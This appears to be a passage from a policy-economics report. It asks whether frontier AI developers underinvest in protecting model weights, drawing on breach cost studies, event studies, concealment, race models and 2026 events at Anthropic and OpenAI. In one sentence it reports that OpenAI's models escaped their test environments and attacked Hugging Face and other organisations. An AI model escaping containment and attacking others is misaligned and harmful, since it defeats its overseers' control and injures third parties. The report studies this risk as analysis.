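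The two readings are compatible. A company that expects to lose $200,000 would be foolish to spend millions preventing it, so its managers can decline to do so without being careless or ignorant. If managers' mistakes explained underinvestment, we would expect companies to pass up precautions that would save them money, whereas an externality would lead them to decline precautions that would mainly save money for others. The externality explanation is strongest when companies' own losses are small, so Romanosky's results favour it, provided that the losses to others are large.

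Verizon's data offer limited evidence that companies seldom pay for those losses. Only 6.4% of claims included payments for external liability, such as lawsuits, regulatory penalties and card-industry fines, and the median payment was about $22,000. Lawsuits can take years, so the share will probably rise as recent claims mature. The share may also be low because many incidents harmed nobody else.

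But Romanosky's findings don't rule out mistakes by managers. A company that sets its budget by the median breach may be spending too little even for its own good, because the median is a poor guide to the expected loss when a few breaches cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Lemos gives the example of the retailer Target, whose 2013 breach had cost it at least $291 million by the time he wrote. Romanosky himself expected companies to carry on as before "unless something big happens", which sounds more like learning from experience than careful calculation.

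Whether managers judge their own losses correctly affects the choice of remedy. If they underestimate their losses, publishing better data should lead them to spend more. If they judge them correctly, better data won't change their spending. If they have been relying on the inflated estimates that Romanosky set out to correct, better data could even lead them to spend less.

### What would prove underinvestment

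To prove that a firm underinvests in security, one must identify a specific measure that it has not bought and that would cost less than the expected losses it would prevent, including losses to others. A low budget or a serious breach is not enough. In the notation of the Gordon-Loeb model, the next dollar of spending must satisfy *−p′(z)(L + E) > 1*, where *p(z)* is the probability of a breach when the firm spends *z*, *L* is the firm's own loss, and *E* is the loss to others.

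The firm's own loss then indicates the cause. If *−p′(z)L* is below 1, the measure would cost the firm more than it saves, so the firm has no private incentive to adopt it. If *−p′(z)L* is above 1, the measure would save the firm more than it costs, and the firm is probably neglecting it because of poor information, a manager with different interests or a mistake.

Suppose a security measure costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of theft by one percentage point. Society benefits from the measure if a theft would cause more than $2 billion in total losses. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and others $5 billion, the developer would rationally refuse to buy the measure, and the externality would cause underinvestment. Refusing would be an error if the developer itself stood to lose $3 billion.

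The empirical studies supply some of the quantities this test needs:

| Source | Loss to the firm | Loss to others | Risk removed by extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Estimated from share prices | Illustrated by individual cases | Not measured |
| Gordon, Loeb and co-authors | Firms' concern about it, not its size | Not measured | Not measured |
| Romanosky | Documented direct costs | Excluded | Not measured |
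| Verizon | Insured losses | Only what the firm had to pay | Not measured |

The last column is the hardest to fill, even though there is plenty of research. Liu and Babar's *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* reviews 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines on the causes and consequences of corporate cyber risk. But companies often increase their security budgets after an attack, so a simple comparison can make spending look as if it causes attacks. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to know when each company spent the money, or find a change in the law that forced some companies to spend more than others.

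Anderson's cash-machine comparison comes closest to such an experiment, since liability differed between countries that used similar machines. It is good evidence that people protect systems better when they bear the losses. But the better-protected banks had smaller security budgets, so the comparison cannot show that the other banks should have spent more, only that they needed to spend their money better.

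Extra money can also fail to buy protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, warns that a shortage of security specialists may leave them unable to use new funds. A firm that waits for a wave of attacks before hiring may have to compete with other firms for the same specialists. Its underinvestment would then be hard to correct, though it could have been avoided cheaply a few years earlier.

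### What carries over to frontier developers

Figures for typical losses, including the 0.4% figure, are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would lose if someone stole its model weights. Most of the money in Verizon's claims went on costs such as ransom payments, diverted invoices, business interruption and recovery. Someone who copies model weights leaves the servers running and sends no ransom demand. The Council classed only 5 of its 290 incidents as espionage and theft of intellectual property. A retailer that loses customer records still has its shops and stock, whereas much of a frontier developer's value may lie in a handful of files.

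Akerlof's model applies less strongly to the security of AI weights than to that of ordinary software, where flaws harm the buyer. A hospital that subscribes to an AI service cannot inspect how the developer guards its weights, and even if it could, it would have little reason to pay for better protection of the weights, as distinct from its own patient records. Certification would therefore improve weight security less than it would improve software security. Investors have more to gain from knowing how well the weights are guarded, since a theft could reduce future profits. Anderson's objection to laboratories that depend on vendors for their fees would apply equally to auditors whom a developer chooses and pays.

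Undetected theft and rare losses are worse problems for frontier developers than for other firms, because state attackers work to stay hidden and managers have almost no record of thefts to learn from. A retailer can consult thousands of insurance claims, but a developer that has never knowingly lost its model weights must rely on expert judgement. Its managers could overestimate or underestimate the risk, so their mistakes might offset the externality or add to it.

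It is also uncertain whether more spending would work against a state. Anderson imagined a large software product with a million bugs, in which a well-funded defender finds 100,000 bugs a year and a lone attacker finds one. There is only a 10% chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug. If a frontier developer's systems were like this, a larger budget might barely reduce the risk of theft, and low spending could be efficient even if a theft would impose an enormous loss on others.

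Anderson proposed making the security-critical part of a system small enough for the defender to find the bugs. He doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make work harder for the programmers they wanted to attract. The approach suits model weights unusually well, since an AI developer could in principle force every request for the files through a small, heavily checked piece of software. But the developer's own researchers would then face the inconvenience that Anderson expected programmers to resist, and spies could still try to recruit the people who maintain the system.

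## How much breaches cost firms in share price and reputation

A developer would have a stronger reason to guard its weights if investors sold its shares and customers left after every breach. The second step of the market-failure case holds that these penalties do not make up for the losses that fall on others. Economists measure the penalties with event studies, which compare a company's share price after bad news with the price it would probably have had otherwise. The Council of Economic Advisers used this method to estimate victims' own losses.

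### How an event study works

The researcher first finds the day on which investors learned of the breach, which may be months after the breach itself. The next step is to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the stock market. In the common "market model",

*expected return = α + β × market return*,

where the researcher estimates *α* and *β* from the company's share price over an earlier period, often about a year. A *β* of 1.2 means that the shares tend to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days, called the window, gives the cumulative abnormal return.

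Suppose a company with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2 announces a breach on day 0. The figures are invented.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| +1 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +1.6% | +0.4% |
| Whole window | +0.5% | +0.6% | −1.0% | −1.6% |

The shares fell by 1% when they were expected to rise by about 0.6%, so the cumulative abnormal return is −1.6%. If the company was worth $50 billion, the breach seems to have cost its shareholders $800 million.

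The result for a single breach means little, because share prices also move for other reasons. If a company's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, it will vary by about 3.5% over three days by chance alone. Averaging over 100 breaches reduces that variation to about 0.35%, so an average fall of 1.6% would be hard to attribute to chance.

The method also measures only the losses that investors did not expect. If they thought there was a one-in-four chance that a company had suffered a $4 billion theft, its market value would already be $1 billion lower before the announcement, which would reduce it by only another $3 billion.

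### Results from ordinary breaches

Early studies disagreed about whether investors reacted much to breaches. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or about $1.65 billion each, within two days. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found only limited evidence of an overall fall in share prices after newspapers reported breaches at American companies. They found a strong negative reaction when intruders had reached confidential data, but no significant reaction otherwise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cited their paper in its July 2023 rule on disclosing cyber incidents, according to the University of North Dakota's *Nistler CoBPA Faculty Research* (2023).

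Later estimates are mostly smaller. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou reported in 2011 that the effect had declined over time. They suggested that investors worried less after reading about many breaches that did the companies no great harm. Hilary, Segal and Zhang also found a limited reaction in *Cyber-Risk Disclosure* (2016). In *Much Ado about Nothing* (2019), Richardson, Smith and Watson found that share prices fell by less than 0.3% on average in the days around the disclosure. Except after a few catastrophic breaches, the gap between breached companies and similar unbreached ones soon disappeared.

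The kind of data stolen explains part of the disagreement. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied attacks from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders took personal information. Shareholders lost significantly only when the stolen data included financial details such as card numbers. Stolen card numbers lead to fraud, lawsuits and lost customers, which reduce the company's profits.

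Lost reputation accounts for less of the damage from a breach than executives often suppose. Economists estimate the reputational penalty by subtracting direct costs, such as legal bills and repairs, from the fall in market value. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, found no such penalty on average for companies that lost customers' information, but found one for companies that lost employees' information. They concluded that direct costs are the main deterrent.

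It is hard to say which of these results applies to model weights. The weights are confidential and extremely valuable, so investors might react strongly, as Campbell and colleagues found they did to breaches of confidential data. But stealing them need not expose anyone's card number or personnel file, so customers would have little reason of their own to leave.

### Breaches that companies conceal

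All these estimates depend on breaches that became public, and companies have some choice about which ones do. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of a cyberattack. The same researchers had earlier compared withheld attacks with disclosed ones, using 276 incidents at 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. In another 86 cases, the company called the breach immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

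| | Company disclosed the attack | Company withheld it and outsiders revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 143 | 47 |
| Average fall in share price, first days | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| Average fall in share price, first month | 0.72% | 3.56% |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |
| Stock analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

Companies thus seem to disclose milder attacks and withhold worse ones. The damage estimates also suggest this, but they cover only 32 cases and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the larger fall in share price may also be investors punishing firms for their silence. The researchers tried to account for this and still found that the withheld attacks were more severe.

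The researchers suggest that investors discount every silent company's shares a little in case it is hiding an attack. A manager who knows of an attack discloses it only if the share price would fall by less than that discount. To estimate the largest loss a manager would disclose, the researchers assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum. The average disclosed loss is 0.72%, so the maximum is twice that, or 1.44%. Withheld attacks lower share prices by 3.56% on average, so the discount for silence would reach that maximum if investors saw about a 40% chance of a hidden attack (0.4 × 3.56% is about 1.4%). Investors rarely suspect a company that strongly, so companies usually lose less by staying silent.

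Event studies therefore understate the damage that breaches do to companies. This gives critics of the market-failure case some support, because the private loss from a serious breach must be larger than the usual 0.3%. But concealment also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent. If exposure would reduce a developer's value by 3.56% and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected penalty is only about 0.36%. The chance of exposure may be even lower for thefts by states, since most of these never become public, according to RAND's national security experts.

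Legal duties to disclose make some difference. Amir and his co-authors found that managers were less likely to trade on an attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when reporting was left to their judgement. State breach laws mainly cover personal information, and model weights are not personal information. The SEC's 2023 rule covers more, but as adopted it applied only once a company had judged an incident material, and it let the US Attorney General delay disclosure on national security grounds. A foreign state's theft of a frontier model is a likely candidate for such a delay.

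### Stolen trade secrets

Trade secrets resemble model weights more closely than customer records do, but there is much less evidence on them. The Council's sample contained only a handful of trade-secret cases.

The best-known large loss is AMSC's. AMSC, an American company, made control software for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, obtained the software by recruiting an engineer at an AMSC subsidiary. The US Justice Department said that AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs. Much of the fall in equity came before AMSC had discovered the theft, when it reported that Sinovel was refusing deliveries, so investors were reacting to lost orders. If the thief had been an intelligence service that didn't build turbines, AMSC might have kept its customer and most of its market value.

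The nearest case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include model weights. Ding began copying them in 2022, prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

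Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth more than $1.6 trillion when prosecutors announced the charges. If its abnormal return varied by only 1% a day, chance would typically move its value by about $28 billion over three days. A theft that cost it $5 billion, about 0.3% of its value, would have been too small to detect against that variation. Investors were also still reacting to a controversy over Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had partly suspended two weeks earlier. Alphabet's share price therefore cannot show whether investors thought the theft had cost billions or nothing.

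A very large company can lose a great deal of money to a breach without a visible fall in its share price. This makes the effect of breaches harder to study, and it also weakens market discipline, because a board cannot learn much from a penalty too small to see.

### What Anthropic told investors

American companies must describe the risks to their business before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, is therefore a rare account of how a frontier developer explains the theft of model weights to investors. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

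*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic said that copying and distillation could let competitors sell similar products more cheaply, which is a loss to Anthropic itself. It added that copies could lack its safety controls and raise national security concerns, which are largely losses to others. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that people using false identities have already applied for jobs at Anthropic and that the company expects more of them. State-backed actors might also put pressure on existing staff.

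Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The passage is about AI disasters in general, but a disaster involving stolen weights would raise the same problem. Shareholders would bear the company's uninsured losses, which gives them a reason to care about prevention. But they can lose no more than the value of their shares, and the victims would bear the rest of the harm.

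Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model while it strengthened its defences against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. This is evidence against the simplest version of the market-failure case, in which developers take no security measures that slow them down, but it does not show that the delay was long enough. Investors can see immediately that a model is delayed but may never learn of a theft the delay prevented.

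### What the stock-market listing adds

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18 and listed them on Nasdaq the next day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at that price. If the percentages from ordinary breaches carried over, a disclosed theft would cost shareholders about $5 billion in the first few days, and a theft exposed by outsiders would cost them about $53 billion within a month. Those sums are serious even for Anthropic, but the studies covered far smaller companies that lost other things, so the figures indicate only the rough scale of the losses.

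Anthropic's listing makes it harder for the company to keep quiet about a theft it knows about. It now has to report material incidents to investors, who can sue if it misleads them, and more analysts will follow it. In the comparison of disclosed and withheld attacks, the companies that disclosed had more analysts following them. Anthropic's shares are also priced daily, which matters to employees who own them and to the company, which may want to sell more.

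None of this helps with a theft that Anthropic has not noticed, because analysts can read accounts and interview customers but cannot see a foreign intelligence service running a copied model. The share price is also a crude measure of security. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, EconoTimes reported. That paper gain of roughly $500 billion is nearly ten times the larger of the two estimated penalties.

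Outside shareholders have limited power over Anthropic. A company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' interests with those of other people its conduct affects and with its stated mission. The board can therefore spend more on security than profit alone would justify, which may do more to protect outsiders than the listing does. But Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce that balance, so a hospital whose network was attacked with a stolen model could not.

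### What an accurate share price leaves out

Suppose investors learned of every theft immediately and judged its consequences perfectly. In the earlier example, a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The developer's market value would fall by only $10 billion, because a share is a claim on the company's future profits and the other $90 billion does not come out of those profits.

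The fall in the share price is investors' estimate of the private loss *L*, so adding it to *L* would count the same loss twice. A manager guided by the share price therefore still spends only $0.35 billion a year on security, when $1.31 billion would be best for society.

Well-informed investors who price the company accurately could push managers who overlook most thefts to raise security spending to that $0.35 billion, but they would have no financial reason to push for more. To close the whole gap, investors would have to mark the company down by $100 billion, ten times the warranted amount.

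Pollution, the textbook externality, offers a test of this reasoning because a factory's customers seldom live downstream of it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. AI developers are in a similar position, since their customers are seldom the people a foreign state would attack.

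Some shareholders bear part of the external loss through their other investments. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose money if a stolen model were used against banks and utilities, so it might reasonably want the developer to spend more on security than the developer's own profits justify. The fund would have to influence the board through votes or persuasion, since its preference doesn't change the value of the developer's shares. It also wouldn't lose money from harms such as a weaker military position or deaths from a biological weapon, except where they damage the companies it owns.

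### Fear of the government

Critics can reply that investors also worry about how the government would respond to a theft. New regulation, lost contracts or an order to withdraw a model would all reduce future profits, so the share price would reflect some of the external loss. The developer's stake then rises from *L* to *L + G*, where *G* is the expected cost of the government's response.

This reply is strong. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to ask whether the company's valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to "switch off its flagship product overnight". According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that failing to keep foreign states away from its technology, or even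 appearing to fail, could lead to regulatory action and lost business.

Suppose a theft in the worked example carried a 30% chance of a government response costing the developer $50 billion. *G* would then be $15 billion, raising the developer's stake from $10 billion to $25 billion. The developer would spend $0.61 billion a year on security instead of $0.35 billion, and the yearly risk of theft would fall from 4.5% to 2.8%, still about twice the socially optimal risk of 1.4%. *G* would have to equal the external loss of $90 billion to remove the underinvestment entirely.

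The threat of government action gives developers a reason to improve security only if better security makes that action less likely. Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026 began when the company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Political risk can therefore affect a developer's revenue, but guarding model weights better would not have prevented such losses. The June restrictions on foreign nationals' access to the models did not follow a known theft.

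A government may also hesitate to punish a supplier it needs. Microsoft remained a major federal supplier after Chinese hackers read US officials' email in its 2023 breach. The penalty also depends on someone outside the company finding out about the theft. A larger *G* can make that less likely, because a developer that expects a ruinous response has a stronger reason to keep a theft secret.

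## Why rival developers hold back on security

Strong security slows a developer down while its competitors continue at their usual pace. According to the third step of the market-failure case, developers therefore accept weaker security than they would choose if they could all improve it together.

### What security costs in speed

A developer protects its secrets by isolating important computers, letting fewer people read code and research notes, and making staff wait for approval before they run certain experiments. Brundage considers the delay a bigger burden than the expense. Fewer people work on each problem, products ship later, and annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor. Most single measures cost little, so companies add them gradually. Guarding model weights causes less delay than guarding research ideas, since few researchers need the weights file.

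Delay matters to the market-failure case because a competitor may gain the profit that a delayed developer loses. The developer in the earlier worked example spends $0.35 billion a year on security and leaves a 4.5% risk. If every dollar of security also cost it a dollar of profit through delay, it would minimise *2z + 2/(1 + 10z)*, spend only $0.22 billion and leave a 6.3% risk.

If a competitor serves the lost customers equally well, society loses nothing from the delay. The social optimum stays at $1.31 billion and a 1.4% risk, so the developer's risk is about 4.5 times the optimal level instead of 3.2 times. But if nobody else can offer what the delayed model would have offered, society loses from the delay too. The optimum then falls to $0.90 billion and a 2% risk, and the developer's risk is again 3.2 times the optimal level. Rivalry therefore adds to underinvestment only to the extent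 that delay moves business from one developer to another.

### Two developers choosing security

A simple game shows how rivalry can leave developers with weak security even when they would all prefer better. Two firms each choose to be secure or lax without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented and include only what matters to the firms themselves.

| | Firm B is secure | Firm B is lax |
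|---|---|---|
| Firm A is secure | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A is lax | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is secure, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being secure. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being secure. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are lax and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were secure. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

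The payoffs hold only if the firms would rather both be secure than both be lax. This is plausible if a thief would compete with them or a theft would bring a government crackdown, since neither firm loses ground to the other when security slows both equally. But if thefts hurt only outsiders, the firms might prefer that both be lax. They would then face no dilemma, and helping them reach an agreement would not improve security.

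If a firm no longer gains by being lax when its rival is secure, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each firm wants to do what the other does. Suppose the government punishes a firm only for falling below its rival's standard, which cuts the payoff for being the lone lax firm from 4 to 2.5. Two secure firms then have no reason to change, because each gets 3. But two lax firms have no reason to change either, because a firm that became secure alone would drop from 2 to 1.

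The result then depends on trust. If A believes that B will be secure with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is *1 + 2q* from being secure and *2 + 0.5q* from being lax, so it should choose security only if *q* is above two-thirds. That much confidence may be hard to reach. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

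A penalty on every lax firm would remove the need for trust. If the penalty lowered a lax firm's payoff by 1.5 whatever its rival did, a lax firm would get 2.5 against a secure rival and 0.5 against a lax one. A secure firm would get 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so each firm would choose to be secure without knowing anything about the other.

Firms that meet repeatedly can also keep each other secure by threatening to become lax if the other does. In the original game, a firm that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in every round until its rival notices and loses 1 in every round after that. If the rival notices after one round, the threat works as long as each firm values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, each firm must value the next round at least 84% as much. Developers who think the race will be decided soon may not care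 enough about later rounds for the threat to work.

### How a lead pays for precautions

Real developers differ in capability and have more than two levels of security to choose from. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models both features. Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. A disaster then follows with probability *1 − s*, where *s* is the winner's level of precaution.

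A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and *1 − e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* equals 1, a team regards a competitor's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *Δ*. If the leader chooses precautions *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s − Δ*, and its expected payoff is then at most *s − Δ*. If the leader wins, the follower's expected payoff is *s(1 − e)*. The follower will therefore take fewer precautions in order to win whenever *s* is greater than *Δ/e*. The leader anticipates this and takes precautions of exactly *Δ/e*, or full precautions if its lead is large enough.

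If full precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead, *Δ* is 0.25. At the highest level of enmity, the leader takes a quarter of the full precautions, which uses up its whole lead. At an enmity of 0.5, it takes half, because the follower is less bothered by losing and so less tempted to skip precautions.

In this model, the leader can still take some precautions despite competition, and it can take more when its lead is longer or its competitor minds losing less. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger usually rises as more teams join, and that it rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Letting developers inspect each other's security would still make a coordination game easier to solve, but an inspection that also revealed how advanced their models were could make the race worse.

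The model concerns accidents. Theft gives the leader another reason for care, because a developer that neglects security to stay ahead can lose its lead if its work is stolen. But the thief and the competitor may be different organisations. If a Chinese company obtained an American developer's weights, the developer might lose ground to China years later or never, whereas it would lose ground to other American developers immediately if it slowed down to protect them.

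### Warnings inside OpenAI

The best evidence that developers make this trade comes from OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the company's practices. They said employees had raised concerns, including with top executives and the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

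Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

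OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show that this programme is working. It also said the shared code store does not contain its model weights and it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. If so, the complaints are better evidence about how well OpenAI protects its research secrets than about how well it protects its weights.

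One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up some speed for security, and that it had put off a good deal of useful security work until then. The discovery of a recording device in OpenAI's offices cannot explain the reassignment, because the company did not find the device until September.

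According to a New York Times investigation carried in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security followed. OpenAI's models later escaped from their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

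The reporters saw the messages, so they are stronger evidence than recollections of what managers seemed to care about. But they concern containing a model more than protecting it from theft. A deadline also doesn't prove rivalry, since a developer with no competitors would still want to start earning money from its model. Only the employees' remarks about Google and Anthropic connect OpenAI's haste to competition, and those remarks are their impressions of management's motives.

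### The recording-device case

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested and charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. Executives often discussed confidential research and strategy in the room, in meetings the engineer was not authorized to attend.

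The engineer has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI said it had found no proof that he took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

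His connection to a foreign state is in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. But a judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the government has asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi ties give him a reason to flee.

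Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence that rivalry makes developers hold back on security. OpenAI believes the device had been in place for only about two days when staff found it, and searching a meeting room for recorders hardly slows research. The case is better evidence that insiders are a threat, and protecting against them slows research considerably because it means restricting what trusted employees can see.

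### Anthropic's narrower standard

Anthropic also had difficulty with insiders in 2025. Its safety policy requires stronger protection as its models become more capable. One level of protection, the ASL-3 Security Standard, is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. It is not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or employees who can request access to systems that process the weights.

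AI Lab Watch writes that Anthropic added the exception for employees at the last minute, presumably because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the older version. The blog objects that the exception probably covers many people, and that an outsider who hacks an employee's account can use that employee's access. Anthropic says it has implemented the standard and that a higher one, ASL-4, would protect its weights against states.

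Competition could plausibly explain the change, because a company that kept the stricter wording might have had to hold back a model until its defences were ready. But AI Lab Watch inferred Anthropic's motive, and the company could instead have concluded that nobody yet knew how to stop a skilled insider without crippling research. Either way, if a developer can relax a standard just before it applies, the standard will not persuade competitors that the developer will stay secure.

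Policy passages quoted by AI Lab Watch show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the risk and OpenAI remained more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own recommendations might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, and promised in that case to push the US government for regulation.

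These clauses are better evidence for the third step than the disputed motive behind one exception, because the companies wrote them in advance. They fit the coordination game, in which a firm will secure itself if others do, but they also fit the argument that one developer's precautions achieve little when another's are weak. Anthropic gave the second reason, writing that its own models would add little risk in that case.

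### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers do sometimes slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

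Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This fits the race model, in which a leader spends some of its lead on precautions, but not a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm always does best by being lax.

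The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which may partly explain the low estimate. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough.

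That estimate makes the delay weaker evidence that a developer will sacrifice much for security on its own. It also weakens the claim that improving security alone would set a developer back too far. If Anthropic can better protect its weights by giving up a few days' progress, competition is a weak reason not to do so. But the estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic could still lose several weeks of sales to a competitor with a newer model.

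Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies can turn a "race to the bottom" into a "race to the top" by competing on safety. This works best for qualities that customers notice, such as whether a model follows instructions. Customers have little reason to pay for well-guarded weights, although governments do have a reason. AI Lab Watch allows that strong security might make a company the US government's preferred partner, which would be worth some delay.

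Developers can also reduce the delay that security causes. AI Lab Watch estimates that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive, and suggests that companies prepare now so they can switch to SL5 quickly when a model requires it. Most of the slowdown would then come only after the switch. Brundage proposes that governments and companies share the cost of research on secure hardware and publish software designs that any developer can use. Making security cheaper and faster to achieve reduces the gain from being lax, and a large enough reduction removes the prisoner's dilemma.

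### Antitrust limits on joint commitments

Developers could escape the dilemma by all agreeing to improve security, but American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

Good intentions are not a reliable antitrust defence for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said they had to stop racing to be safe would be making a similar claim.

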